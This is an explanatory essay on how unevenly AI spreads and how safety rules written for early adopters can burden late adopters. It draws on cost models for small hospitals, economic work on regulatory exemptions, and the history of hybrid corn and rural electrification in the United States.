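# The Uneven Spread of AI and Safety Rules Written for Early Adopters

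## How technologies spread unevenly, and how a safety rule can assume adoption

Artificial intelligence reaches some people, firms and places well before others. The places it reaches late tend to be short of what makes it useful, such as steady electricity, fast internet, trained staff and working public institutions. Meanwhile, governments, courts, professional bodies and AI companies are writing rules to keep AI safe, and many of those rules come from places where AI is already common. Such a rule can work badly elsewhere. A small hospital, for example, may lack the staff to comply with it, or may lose a tool that would have helped its patients. Relaxing the rule is also risky, because people in late-adopting places often have the least protection when an AI system goes wrong.

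No single founding text sets out this problem. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo note in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that researchers in agriculture, sociology, economics and political science have studied how technologies spread, using competing definitions. A largely separate group, mainly lawyers and computer scientists, studies AI rules. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* comes close to joining the two subjects, with one chapter on what countries need before AI works for them and another on how to regulate it.

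Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time across people, firms, sectors and places. Early adopters take up the technology before most others do, and late adopters take it up after most others or never.

### The adoption curve

The classic case is hybrid corn, a cross-bred seed that yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the older kinds and that became available in the American Corn Belt in the early 1930s. The economist Zvi Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, compared its spread from region to region and found much the same S-shaped curve almost everywhere. Planting began slowly, sped up until about the halfway point, then slowed again as it neared a final level. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

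share of users at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling, the share that the technology eventually reaches. The number b is Griliches's measure of speed. When b is 1, a region takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling, and when b is 0.5, it takes eight. The number a shifts the curve earlier or later, and half the eventual users have adopted when t = −a/b.

Regions differed in when they adopted hybrid corn, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had a tenth of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached a tenth only after 1948. Hybrids also spread faster in Iowa once adoption had begun. By 1959 they covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. Griliches expected the South to level off at 70 to 80 percent, and the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had already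 levelled off at 30 to 60 percent.

Hybrid corn reached the South late because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality, seed companies went first to the areas with the biggest markets, and most southern experiment stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. An Alabama farmer who planted old seed in 1940 probably had no good hybrid to choose. A rule written in Iowa that year on the assumption that farmers could get hybrid seed would have punished him for something he could not fix. Farmers on the western fringe, by contrast, kept the old seed because they correctly judged that hybrids did not pay on poor land.

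Fink and colleagues review the two main ways economists explain the S-shape. In one, potential users differ in size, skills and costs, and each adopts when adoption starts to pay. In the other, adoption depends on what others do, most simply because news and experience from earlier users remove doubts. If late adopters are only slow to hear, a safety rule that assumes adoption hurts them for a few years, and a grace period solves the problem. If they are late because their circumstances differ, the problem lasts as long as the circumstances do. Griliches's regional data point mostly to circumstances. But Iowa farmers first tried the seed on a small part of their land, which looks like learning. Griliches also admitted that poor land and poor people went together so closely that he could hardly tell their effects apart.

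### Arrival and use

A technology can arrive in a country and still be used very little. Economists therefore measure the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to arrive, separately from the intensity of use, which is how much people use it after it arrives.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), by Comin and Mestieri, estimates when 25 technologies from the past two centuries arrived in 139 countries and how much people there used them. Comin and Mestieri observed that a technology's adoption curve has roughly the same shape in every country. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means people use it less. The average lag was 42 years. Poor countries have narrowed the gap in arrival times, but the gap in use has widened with newer technologies. Non-Western countries averaged 47 percent of the Western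 level of use. When Comin and Mestieri put these patterns into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of the widening in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. They did not try to explain why use diverged.

Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer technologies added and got similar averages, a lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53 percent. For 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, however, developing economies were level with advanced ones or ahead of them. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, describes the gap in use as now narrowing.

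Mobile broadband coverage data are weak evidence of adoption because they count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. By the World Bank's figures, 3.4 billion people have no access to mobile internet, and about 3.1 billion of them live in areas with a mobile broadband signal. Cost is one reason they are offline. Anyone who relies on a coverage map to draft a rule with an online step will overlook them.

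### General-purpose technologies and their complements

AI is one of the few technologies that economists call general-purpose, because they affect the whole economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions in the industries that use them. Steam, electricity and the internet are the standard examples. Each reached poorer countries faster than the one before, and AI has reached them fastest of all.

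A technology can arrive long before it brings much benefit. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Economists use the term "complements" for the things a technology needs around it to work well, such as power, connectivity, skills, local data and institutions. The World Bank divides the complements of AI into two kinds. Some are needed to run a system at all, like electricity and staff who know how to use it. Others fit the system to local conditions. One tool used in Nigeria fit poorly because it was trained on data from high-income countries. It recommended far too many laboratory tests, following the medical practices of richer health systems.

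Who benefits from a technology depends on who has its complements, the other things needed to use it. Complements are slow to build, and when one shortage ends, another often appears. A country can skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones, but it still needs electricity. Markets also supply complements unevenly. In many developing countries, utilities must sell power to rural households below cost, so they lose money on each extra unit and ration supply.

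Even when people have everything they need to use a technology, some will sensibly choose not to adopt it. Shops in poor countries rarely install camera-based checkout systems, because cashiers cost less than the equipment.

Adoption also varies by sector within rich economies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, while diagnostic tools that matched doctors in research settings often needed another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, have particular difficulty finding expertise and covering costs. Experts disagree about whether these gaps will close quickly.

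### What safe adoption requires

The developer that builds an AI system and the deployer that uses it usually share the work of making it safe. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still not know how it will behave in a particular clinic, so some of the work falls to the deployer. Safe adoption means using an AI system with the means to test it locally, notice and correct its errors, and fall back on something else.

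Suppose two clinics buy the same software for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The first tries it on 200 old scans whose diagnoses it already knows. A doctor rechecks a random sample every month, the vendor adjusts the settings when she finds a fault, and a radiologist in the nearest city reads the scans if the software fails. The second clinic has no stored scans, nobody who can read an X-ray, no support contract and no radiologist within a day's travel. Both have adopted AI, but if the software keeps missing a form of the disease common in the area, the first clinic will probably find out within months, while the second may never find out.

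In Thailand, nurses used a Google Health tool that checked photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It rejected more than a fifth of their images because the lighting in the clinics was unsuitable, and uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took over a minute. The nurses could at least see when the tool rejected an image, and they had an imperfect fallback. They read the written histories of those patients and, because specialists were far away and hard to reach, sent home the ones who seemed unlikely to have the condition.

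A failure is worse when it is hidden. A research group affiliated with the University of Oxford trained a model on British hospital records to sort patients with suspected COVID-19. The model performed much worse on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where the patients were different. Nobody would have noticed this from a single result, so finding it took a local test.

Few of the governments that most need such tests can run them. In the World Bank's survey of 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies, about 80 percent had no means, or only basic means, of evaluating their AI systems.

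### Four ways a rule can assume adoption

A safety rule assumes adoption when its writers take for granted that everyone it affects already has AI, or the staff, records and connections that go with it. This assumption often takes one of four forms.

A capacity duty is a legal duty that only a user with trained staff, good records or money for testing can fulfil. For example, a law might require every hospital and clinic that uses AI to keep technical logs and appoint a trained supervisor. A city hospital could do this with its existing staff, but a clinic with two nurses could not. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which uses evidence from four African countries, explains that before an organisation can comply with the European Union's AI Act, it must establish which AI systems it uses, what role it plays for each, and whether anyone has modified or rebranded them. The World Bank advises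 late adopters to adapt AI to local conditions, but adapting a system may change the duties that come with it.

How much harm such duties do is disputed. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) predicts that uniform obligations will shut out actors with few resources or push them toward unregulated alternatives. This prediction is carried over from work on education and overlooks the Act's own recognition that smaller enterprises need support. Compliance that exists mainly on paper may be a more common failure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle these duties, warns that this can happen when companies lack organisational capacity, and that it barely changes what happens to people.

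An AI-only channel is a service or check that a person can use or pass only with AI or digital access, such as a benefits office that takes claims only through a smartphone app. People can also face such a channel without using any technology themselves. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised food grain because a government's AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. The government had adopted the system without a good way to notice its mistakes, and journalists and civil society groups later traced thousands of such exclusions to it.

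A duty to use AI is a legal or professional standard that treats failing to use an available AI tool as a fault. A court might find a rural doctor negligent for reading a scan without the software that city hospitals use. But it can be unclear whether a tool counts as available. The doctor's internet connection may be too weak to run the software, or she may have good reason to doubt that it works well on her patients.

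Restricted release means offering a model only to chosen organisations, countries or vetted users, for safety or security reasons. A developer might give a model that finds security holes in software to large, vetted companies and leave out a small town's water utility. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which examines how to give defenders better access to AI than attackers, explains why the small utility is the harder case. Leading organisations have strong incentives of their own to adopt AI, while critical services with immature security do not, and defenders often adopt it later than attackers. The restriction also keeps the model from people who would attack the utility, so whether the utility gains or loses depends on how soon attackers get something equivalent another way.

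### The opposite worry

Lighter rules can hurt late adopters just as badly. Many of AI's harms don't require the complements that its benefits do. A fraudster can use a cloned voice on anyone who has a telephone. The World Bank says that deepfakes and mass phishing spread quickly where cybersecurity and enforcement are weak, whether or not the people they hit have any use for AI.

Late-adopting countries are also less able to repair the damage. Many can draft a sound data protection law, but their regulators lack the money and people to apply it. Even in the Netherlands, which has strong institutions, AI-driven false allegations of benefits fraud affected 26,000 parents and led to the government's resignation. A country with weaker courts and a smaller press might have taken much longer to discover the same mistake.

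Rules do not always slow adoption. About 43 percent of senior officials in low- and lower-middle-income economies told the World Bank that a lack of relevant policies and standards was a key constraint on their government's own use of AI. Other evidence suggests that rules can slow adoption. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took five years to reach 80 percent of cotton cropland in South Africa and roughly ten in the United States, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. But that comparison measures only speed, and a crop or a piece of software can spread quickly without being safe.

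A clinic with nobody to fill in the compliance forms often has nobody to notice when the software is wrong. If a regulator exempts the clinic, its patients lose a check they needed. If the regulator insists on the full rule, the clinic may drop a useful tool, sign forms that nobody reads, or switch to an unregulated product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same dilemma for policy as a whole, where rules built for fast adoption may come too early and rules built for slow adoption may be too weak. Which error is worse depends on how dangerous the tool is, what the clinic would use instead, and whether someone else, such as the developer, can do the testing that the clinic cannot.

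## Economic models: when one rule for all costs late adopters more than it protects them

Some safety duties cost about the same wherever they apply. A hospital that must test an AI tool on its own patients needs someone who can design and run the test, whether it has 25 beds or 500. Economists call this a fixed cost, and a small hospital has fewer patients to spread it over.

### Two hospitals and one assessment rule

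In a hypothetical example, an AI tool that flags early signs of infection is worth $1,000 per bed a year. Without a local assessment, its mistakes cause $300 of expected harm per bed (the cost of the harm multiplied by its probability). An assessment removes this harm and costs a hospital of any size $60,000 a year.

Without a rule, a 500-bed hospital that skips the assessment gains $350,000 a year from the tool. If a rule makes it pay for the assessment, it gains $440,000. A 25-bed hospital gains $17,500 from the unassessed tool but would lose $35,000 if it had to pay for the assessment, so under the rule it gives up the tool.

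| Beds | Tool without assessment | Tool with assessment | What the hospital does under the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $17,500 | −$35,000 | Gives up the tool | −$17,500 |
| 60 | $42,000 | $0 | Gains nothing either way | −$42,000 |
| 100 | $70,000 | $40,000 | Pays and keeps the tool | −$30,000 |
| 200 | $140,000 | $140,000 | Pays and keeps the tool | $0 |
| 500 | $350,000 | $440,000 | Pays and keeps the tool | +$90,000 |

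The rule does the most damage to a 60-bed hospital, which is on the point of giving up on the tool. The 100-bed hospital also loses, although an inspector would find it using the tool and complying in full. If a country has six 25-bed hospitals for every 500-bed one, the six small hospitals together lose $105,000, more than the large one gains.

The $90,000 gain also depends on who pays for the harm. A 500-bed hospital that paid for all of it would buy the assessment without a rule, because the assessment costs $60,000 and prevents $150,000 of harm. The rule changes the hospital's behaviour only if the hospital pays for less than 40 percent of the harm and patients bear the rest.

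The law professor Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 article on exemptions for small firms, gives a general formula. If a rule has a fixed cost FC, a further cost α per unit of size and a benefit β per unit of size, exempting a site raises the total when

size < FC / (β − α)

Here FC is $60,000, β is $300 and α is zero, so the cutoff is 200 beds. A cheaper assessment lowers the cutoff. If one assessor served many small hospitals for $4,000 a site, the 25-bed hospital would be left with $21,000, more than it gets from the unassessed tool. Only hospitals with 13 beds or fewer would then be better off exempt.

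### How realistic the costs are

*Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of AI in children's imaging, cites a health system that expected to spend $1.7 million over five years on four tools, or $85,000 per tool per year. The estimate covers labour and service as well as testing. According to the review, there is no known costing of every step, from evaluation before use to monitoring afterwards.

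In Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford's chief data scientist for health care says that auditing two models took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. Those hours amount to about three weeks of one person's time, so wages are probably not the main obstacle. A small hospital may have nobody who can do the work. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any American health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use.

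Small hospitals also cannot hire experts in proportion to their size. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) describes a health system where ten staff supported an AI note-taking tool for more than 2,400 clinicians, about one for every 240. At that ratio, a hospital with 20 clinicians would need a twelfth of a position, which is too little to hire for. Costs also continue after installation, and Mayo Clinic's AI chief finds upkeep far more expensive than expected, according to *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026). All this evidence comes from large organisations. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026) concludes that reports from leading Chinese hospitals cannot show what poorer ones could afford.

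The example assumes, too generously, that an assessment removes all the harm. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, a tool that prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life care became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. A routine check found the fault, but by then the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. If an assessment removed only $200 of the $300 of harm per bed, the cutoff would rise from 200 beds to 300.

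A fixed cost is easier to bear when it falls on the developer, who can spread it across customers, but this does little for late adopters in small markets. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that making one system comply with the EU AI Act can cost as much as €400,000. That is €400 each when spread over 1,000 hospitals, but €40,000 each when spread over ten clinics that need a tool in a minority language.

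### When the rule is right to stop the tool

If the unassessed tool instead causes $1,200 of expected harm per bed, the 25-bed hospital's use of it creates a net loss of $5,000 a year, and the rule is justified in this case. Without the rule, the hospital might keep using the tool, because if patients bear the harm, the hospital sees only the $25,000 of value.

Bradford's formula alone gives the wrong answer here. It sets the cutoff at $60,000 / $1,200, or 50 beds, and so exempts the hospital. The formula counts the cost of the rule as $60,000, but the hospital can drop the tool and lose only $25,000. Bradford makes this correction himself, saying that a regulator should count a firm's cheapest response, even if that is closing down. Giving up $25,000 to avoid $30,000 of harm is worthwhile. In the original example, the hospital gives up the same $25,000 to avoid only $7,500 of harm, so the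 case for exempting it stands.

Harm per bed may also be higher in small hospitals. Richard Pierce, another law professor, argues that small firms cause more than their share of the wrongs that regulation tries to prevent. Bradford replies that some exemption is still efficient, if we ignore the cost of administering it, because the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost does not. But what a site loses by dropping a tool also shrinks towards zero as the site gets smaller, so this argument fails for sites that can stop using the tool.

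For those sites, the test is whether harm per bed exceeds value per bed. The small hospital's harm would have to be more than three times the $300 in the original example. That is plausible if the tool's failures go unnoticed and nobody there can check it, but much less plausible if staff see its mistakes at once. Central Montana Medical Center, a 25-bed hospital, uses AI to reduce clinicians' paperwork, according to a case study from the American Hospital Association (2026). A doctor can correct a badly drafted note before signing it, but when a tool misses an infection, she has nothing in front of her to correct.

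### What exemptions change

Economists use the term "tiering" for lighter rules for smaller firms. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) presents an early formal model of it. The case for tiering is that a uniform rule burdens the smallest firms most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches that conclusion from studies of European data protection law and favors India's approach, which reserves the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data.

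But exemptions also have drawbacks. Regulators must enforce the threshold, firms must work out whether they qualify, and some firms will change their behaviour to stay exempt. Suppose a regulator exempts any hospital that uses the tool on fewer than 200 beds. A 250-bed hospital that ignores harm to patients gains $190,000 if it uses the tool on every bed and pays for the assessment, but $199,000 if it uses the tool on 199 beds and avoids the assessment. Once harm to patients is counted, the second option is worth $139,300. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an Australian Treasury article, likewise find that tiering can raise the net benefit of regulation while discouraging small firms from growing.

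*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) shows that the best exemption is hard to find even in a simple model. Firms in the model differ in efficiency and all cause some harm, and compliance reduces harm per unit of output but does not eliminate it. Raising the size limit for exemption frees more firms from the rule, and each unit they produce then does more harm. But some of them cut output to get under the limit. The net effect can go either way, and a higher compliance cost does not by itself justify a wider exemption.

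Kaplow also finds that a rule can raise welfare by driving out firms whose output did more harm than good. A count of hospitals that stopped using AI would therefore not show whether a rule had worked, because it would combine hospitals that dropped harmful tools with those that dropped useful ones.

### Who decides how much checking is enough

The discussion so far has assumed that the amount of checking is set at the right level. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model what happens when professionals who are paid for checking help shape the rule. A radiologist who earns a fee for each report gains from software that speeds up her work and loses from software that replaces the report. Her profession therefore supports AI at first and may turn against it as it improves.

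If the profession influences only how widely insurers and public payers adopt AI, patients get too little of the more autonomous kind, and the value they miss on the next case grows as the software improves. If it also influences how many professional reviews each use must have, the rule requires more reviews than patients would choose. Unless it runs into a ceiling on reviews, the excess per case is

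t = θ / (λc)

where θ is the profit on one review, λ is the weight the policymaker gives to patients, and c measures how fast patients lose as the number of reviews moves away from their ideal.

The review requirement applies to a type of use, so it is the same in a city full of radiologists and in a district with none. In the district, it can block the tool altogether, even though the tool takes little work from anyone there. The model does not cover this case, because it assumes that providers always supply the reviews. The result also depends on how professionals are paid. Under a fixed payment per patient, each extra review takes the provider's time and brings in no money, so the same influence leads to too little review. Fooken and colleagues do not claim that any real rule came about this way, and they accept that uncertainty about a tool's performance is a sound reason for more review.

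### When a service has only one way in

Fixed costs do not explain the harm done by an AI-only channel. Here the people who lose are the ones who cannot use it. Let a be the share of people who can use the channel, g the gain to each of them, and L the loss to each person who cannot. The rule lowers the total when (1 − a)L is greater than ag, or

L/g > a / (1 − a)

At 50 percent coverage the break-even ratio is 1, so the rule does net harm if an excluded person loses more than a user gains. At 80 percent the ratio is 4, and at 95 percent it is 19.

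At 95 percent coverage, an app-only rule lowers the total if each excluded person loses more than 19 times what each user gains. That can happen because the two amounts are often very different in kind. Suppose a benefits app saves each user a $5 bus fare, while anyone who cannot use it misses a $100 payment. The loss is 20 times the gain, so the rule lowers the total. If the office also saves $5 in staff time per user and that money goes to public use, the gain doubles and the rule raises the total, though each excluded person still loses $100.

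A national average can hide a region where the rule does harm. Suppose a country has 90 percent coverage, each user gains $10, and each excluded person loses $60. The loss is 6 times the gain, below the break-even ratio of 9, so the rule produces a net gain nationally. But if a fifth of the population lives in a region with 60 percent coverage, and the rest of the country has 97.5 percent, the region's break-even ratio is only 1.5. For every 100 people in the country, the well-connected part gains $660 and the poorly connected region loses $360. Keeping another route open in that region would raise the national gain from $300 to $660, before the cost of running it. The rule would not produce a net gain in the region until coverage there reached about 86 percent.

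The formula treats a dollar lost by a poor person as equal to a dollar gained by a richer one, which probably understates the harm. It also ignores that the rule may persuade people to get connected, which would help those who had been delaying but not those who have no signal.

### The cost of staying outside a growing network

The loss L may also grow as coverage rises. Tongia and Wilson (2011), in *The Flip Side of Metcalfe’s Law*, start from a rule of thumb for telephone-like networks. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so Metcalfe's law takes its value V as proportional to n². The usual way to measure an outsider's disadvantage is to divide that value among the members:

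cost of exclusion per person = V / n

By this measure, an outsider to a network of 19 people loses 19² / 19, or 19 units, whether one person is outside or 181 are. Tongia and Wilson think this misses something, and they divide by the number of people left out of a total population N:

cost of exclusion per person = V / (N − n)

With 19 members in a population of 20, the one outsider bears a cost of 361 under the new measure. In a population of 200, each of the 181 outsiders bears about 2. The old and new measures are equal when half the population has joined, and after that the new one rises steeply.

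In one illustration, one of ten internet users switches from dial-up to broadband each year. A small web page takes 0.24 seconds to load on broadband and 4.3 seconds on dial-up. If pages stay the same size, nobody on dial-up is worse off when others switch. If pages grow as broadband spreads, the last dial-up user waits around 40 seconds for a page, even though the group's total waiting time has started to fall. People who are not online are similarly worse off when banks close branches as other customers move online.

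The ratio of the new measure to the old one is n / (N − n). Because n/N is the share a, this equals a / (1 − a), the break-even ratio for an AI-only channel. The two ratios match because Tongia and Wilson's formula assumes that the outsiders' combined loss equals V, the insiders' combined gain. The loss and gain therefore cancel at every level of coverage, so the formula, taken literally, implies that a growing network would never make society better off. Tongia and Wilson call the formula an upper bound, and say that without data they cannot tell how much of the insiders' gain comes at the outsiders' expense.

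The real cost is probably lower. The last few members add less to a network than n² implies, some outsiders do not want to join, and most have another route, such as a telephone or a queue at an office. People also usually switch before they are the last ones left. The one real data set that Tongia and Wilson discuss, on California hospital charges, did not at first match their expectation that uninsured patients would face the highest charges relative to cost. Private insurers faced slightly higher ones. One of the study's researchers explained that many uninsured patients never pay their bills, so those who do pay may bear more than the average suggests.

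Network effects are also weaker for AI than for the telephone. A clinic's X-ray software does not become more useful when a clinic elsewhere buys it, as a telephone does when more people have one. The loss to people without AI grows mainly when the alternative gets worse, for instance when an office that handles most claims by app cuts its counter staff. A rule that makes the app compulsory removes the alternative at once, and an excluded person can then lose more than Tongia and Wilson's upper bound, which depends partly on other routes staying open. Tongia and Wilson ask whether governments should aim for basic broadband for everyone before faster broadband for those already connected.

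### A lower standard for poorer places

Exempting the 25-bed hospital exposes its patients to $300 of expected harm per bed that patients in the city do not face. One objection is that this is unjust, because people who already have worse care also get the less safe tool. Rural Americans have reason to worry, since Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that a $50 billion federal programme is about to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, with little evidence that such tools improve access or health there.

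But having no tool can be worse. In the original example, applying the same standard to everyone leaves the small hospital without the tool and its patients $17,500 a year worse off. The review of children's imaging warns that the cost of AI tools could leave underserved regions further behind.

The reply holds only if the harm is about $300 per bed, and finding that out takes the local assessment that the exemption removes. If the harm is actually $1,200 per bed, the exempt hospital does $5,000 of net damage a year and may never learn of it. The total also does not show who is hurt, since many patients may each gain a little from faster care while a few suffer a serious missed diagnosis.

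Both sides also assume that the small hospital must pay for its own assessment. At $4,000 a site, a shared assessor would prevent $7,500 of harm and give the hospital's patients the same protection as city patients. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI use is growing in healthcare* that an Oklahoma researcher makes a similar case for public money, arguing for investment in rural hospitals that cannot afford to evaluate AI safely.

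## The historical record: how electricity reached American farms

In 1930 nearly nine in ten nonfarm homes in the United States had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Farms had almost caught up by the mid-1950s. A power line, like the small hospital's assessment, has a large fixed cost, and a farm district has few customers to share it. In the same decades the federal Bureau of Standards was drafting a national safety code for electric lines, and its engineers had to decide how much of it to apply in places with few people and little money.

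### Why the lines stopped at the edge of town

A mile of line costs about the same whether it passes forty houses or three. *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik 2020) reports that utilities put the cost of reaching farms at up to $2,000 a mile. At $2,000, the line costs $50 a house with forty houses to the mile and $667 with three. According to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's popular history of its own work, farmers usually had to pay for the line themselves, at $2,000 to $3,000 a mile, and then paid more than city people for the power.

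The companies also doubted that farmers would buy enough electricity. In 1923 their trade association set up a committee to study the farm market, and the committee ran a six-mile line to 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota. It filled ten of the farmhouses with almost every electric appliance then on the market. The farmers reported higher output and happier lives, but accounts differ on whether they paid for their power, which weakens the project as evidence of a market. Sablik says the farmers got it free, while the agency's history describes their electric bills rising as their operating costs fell.

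In 1935 a committee of utilities told Morris Cooke, the engineer who had just become first head of the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), that very few farms that needed electricity for major work still lacked it. At the time, 89 percent of farms got no electricity from a power station. Cooke answered that for every farm with electricity in the Mississippi Valley, seven had cars and four had telephones. The companies were right, though, that farmers lacked the money to wire their buildings and buy appliances, and Congress later let the REA lend for both.

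Weak competition may also have discouraged power companies from extending their lines to farms. The economic historian John Neufeld, whom Sablik cites, points out that power companies competed to claim cities in the 1920s. By the 1930s, large holding companies owned many of them, and few rivals threatened to claim rural areas.

### A line built for farms

Cooke added up the labour and materials for a rural line, and in 1933 he published a price $300 to $1,500 a mile below what the power companies claimed. The REA's engineers then redesigned the line, and each change made the next one easier.

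They began with the voltage. Town lines commonly ran at 2,300 volts, and the new farm lines ran at 6,900. Let P be the power that farms at the far end draw, V the voltage, r the resistance of a mile of line (both wires together) and L the length in miles. The current is P/V, and pushing it through the wires uses up a voltage of (P/V) × r × L. As a share of the voltage sent out, that is

share of voltage lost = PrL / V²

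For the same wire, load and percentage of power lost, the maximum length of a line rises with the square of its voltage. A 6,900-volt line can therefore run nine times as far as a 2,300-volt line, because its voltage is three times as high.

Suppose a line supplies farms drawing 23 kilowatts, has a resistance of 4 ohms a mile, and can lose up to 5 percent of its voltage. At 2,300 volts, the current is 10 amperes and the line loses 40 volts a mile, so it reaches its limit of 115 volts after about 2.9 miles. At 6,900 volts, the current is a third as large and the line loses 13.3 volts a mile, so it can run almost 26 miles before reaching its limit of 345 volts. The Bureau of Standards' *Discussion of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1928) had already noted a trend towards higher voltages on long rural lines.

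Most of the new lines carried single-phase power, which is enough for lights and small motors, instead of the three-phase power used for big factory machines. A single-phase line needs only two wires, so crews could fix one to the top of the pole and the other below it, without a crossarm.

Because the current was small, the wire could be thin. But thin wire has to be strong if it is to hang between distant poles. The sag in the middle of a span is roughly

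sag = wS² / 8T

where w is the weight of a foot of wire, S is the distance between poles and T is the tension. The REA cut the number of poles per mile from about 30 to 18, which stretched the average span from 176 feet to 293. To keep the same sag, the tension had to be about 2.8 times as high. Ordinary soft copper stretches permanently under that kind of pull once ice and wind are added, so the engineers turned to high-strength wire, such as aluminium strands around a steel core.

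The rest of the saving came from repeating the same work. The REA standardized the hardware and sent specialized crews down the road one behind another, like an assembly line in which the workers moved instead of the product. A boy in the back of a truck threw out a stake every 300 feet, measuring with a rope. Other crews then dug the holes, dropped off the poles, bolted on the brackets, raised the poles and strung the wire. One contractor averaged about four and a half miles a day on a 75-mile job. Some borrowers planned their routes on free road maps from filling stations.

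In the winter of 1938, the worst sleet storm in the local records soon tested the light construction in eastern Iowa. It brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles and broke telephone wires in over 200,000 places. On the REA-financed lines, only one pole snapped and the wires broke in 200 places, although 17 miles of poles fell over and had to be put back up. The agency's history doesn't give the mileage of either network, so failure rates can't be calculated from these numbers, but the difference is very large.

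### What a mile of line cost

The usual summary is that the cost of a mile fell from $2,000 to $825. Several different figures lie behind it.

| Dollars per mile | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 3,000 | What a utility usually charged farmers for a line |
| 1,500 to 2,000 | Cost of building a rural line before the REA |
| 941 | Average of nine REA projects, end of 1936 |
| Under 825 | Average for REA borrowers, 1939 |
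| Under 800 | The REA's "over-all" cost, 1941 |

The last figure comes from the Rural Electrification Administration's *Electricity for the Farm through REA* (1941), a pamphlet for farmers. The fall to $825 is 59 percent from the top of the earlier range and 45 percent from the bottom. Other accounts put the later cost as low as $600 or $538. Those figures probably cover only part of the cost, such as poles, wire and labour without engineering or legal work, since the agency claimed only "less than $800" in 1941.

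Even the 45 percent fall was not entirely due to engineering. Wages and prices were lower in the late 1930s than in the 1920s, and farmers did a good deal of unpaid work that a power company would have had to pay for. The REA refused to lend money to buy rights of way from members, so volunteers went from farm to farm and had collected more than a million signatures by 1941. In some poor districts, members cut and set the poles themselves and put their wages towards house wiring.

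### Loans, cooperatives and house wiring

President Roosevelt created the REA by executive order in May 1935, with $100 million from a relief programme for the unemployed. Cooke insisted on making it a lender. He expected power companies to apply, but the few that did proposed rural rates so high that he wouldn't consider them, and his first four loans went to three farmers' cooperatives and a town. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 then gave nonprofit borrowers preference. It provided $40 million a year for ten years, for loans of up to 25 years at the interest rate the government paid on its long-term debt. The loans could serve only people who lived outside towns of more than 1,500 and had no power from a central station. The REA's head also had to certify that each borrower could repay.

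Cheaper lines and long loans both lowered each farm's yearly cost. With three farms to the mile, a line costing $825 a mile comes to $275 a farm, or about $16 a year when repaid over 25 years at 3 percent. On the same terms, a line costing $2,000 a mile would have cost each farm about $38 a year. Neither yearly figure includes the electricity or the cost of running the system.

Farmers had to form a company before they could borrow. They elected directors, hired a lawyer and signed up neighbours at $5 each, which one South Carolina organizer remembered as looking as big as a tabletop. If they found three members per mile, the REA would probably lend. Many states had no law allowing electric cooperatives, so the agency's lawyers wrote a model law in 1937, and 23 states had acted by 1940.

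The requirement of three members per mile still shut people out. Farms too far from the line, or with too few willing neighbours, had to wait because each extension had to pay for itself. One Georgia farmer was told that a line to his house would cost $165. Instead, he spent $50 to roll the house across the fields, and came back a week later with his $5 membership fee.

Farmhouses needed wiring before they could use power from the new lines. Wiring a farm cost about $70, more than four years of payments on the line, and the REA cut this to about $55 by having whole neighbourhoods sign up together. It also lent money to the cooperatives, which could relend up to 80 percent of a member's wiring cost, usually at 6 percent interest. Similar loans paid for plumbing and appliances. The REA financed these complements to electricity because a cooperative whose members used power only for lighting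 would sell too little to repay its debt.

About 744,000 farms, or 10.9 percent, had central-station power at the end of 1934, and 1.87 million had it by June 1940. About half of farms had it by the end of the Second World War, and nearly all did by around 1960. Fewer than 1 percent of the federal loans for rural power lines defaulted. In the logistic formula that Griliches used for hybrid corn, going from 11 to 50 percent in about ten and a half years gives a growth rate b of 0.2, at which adoption takes about twenty years to rise from 12 to 88 percent. A farmer could buy hybrid seed on his own but needed his neighbours to join him in getting a power line.

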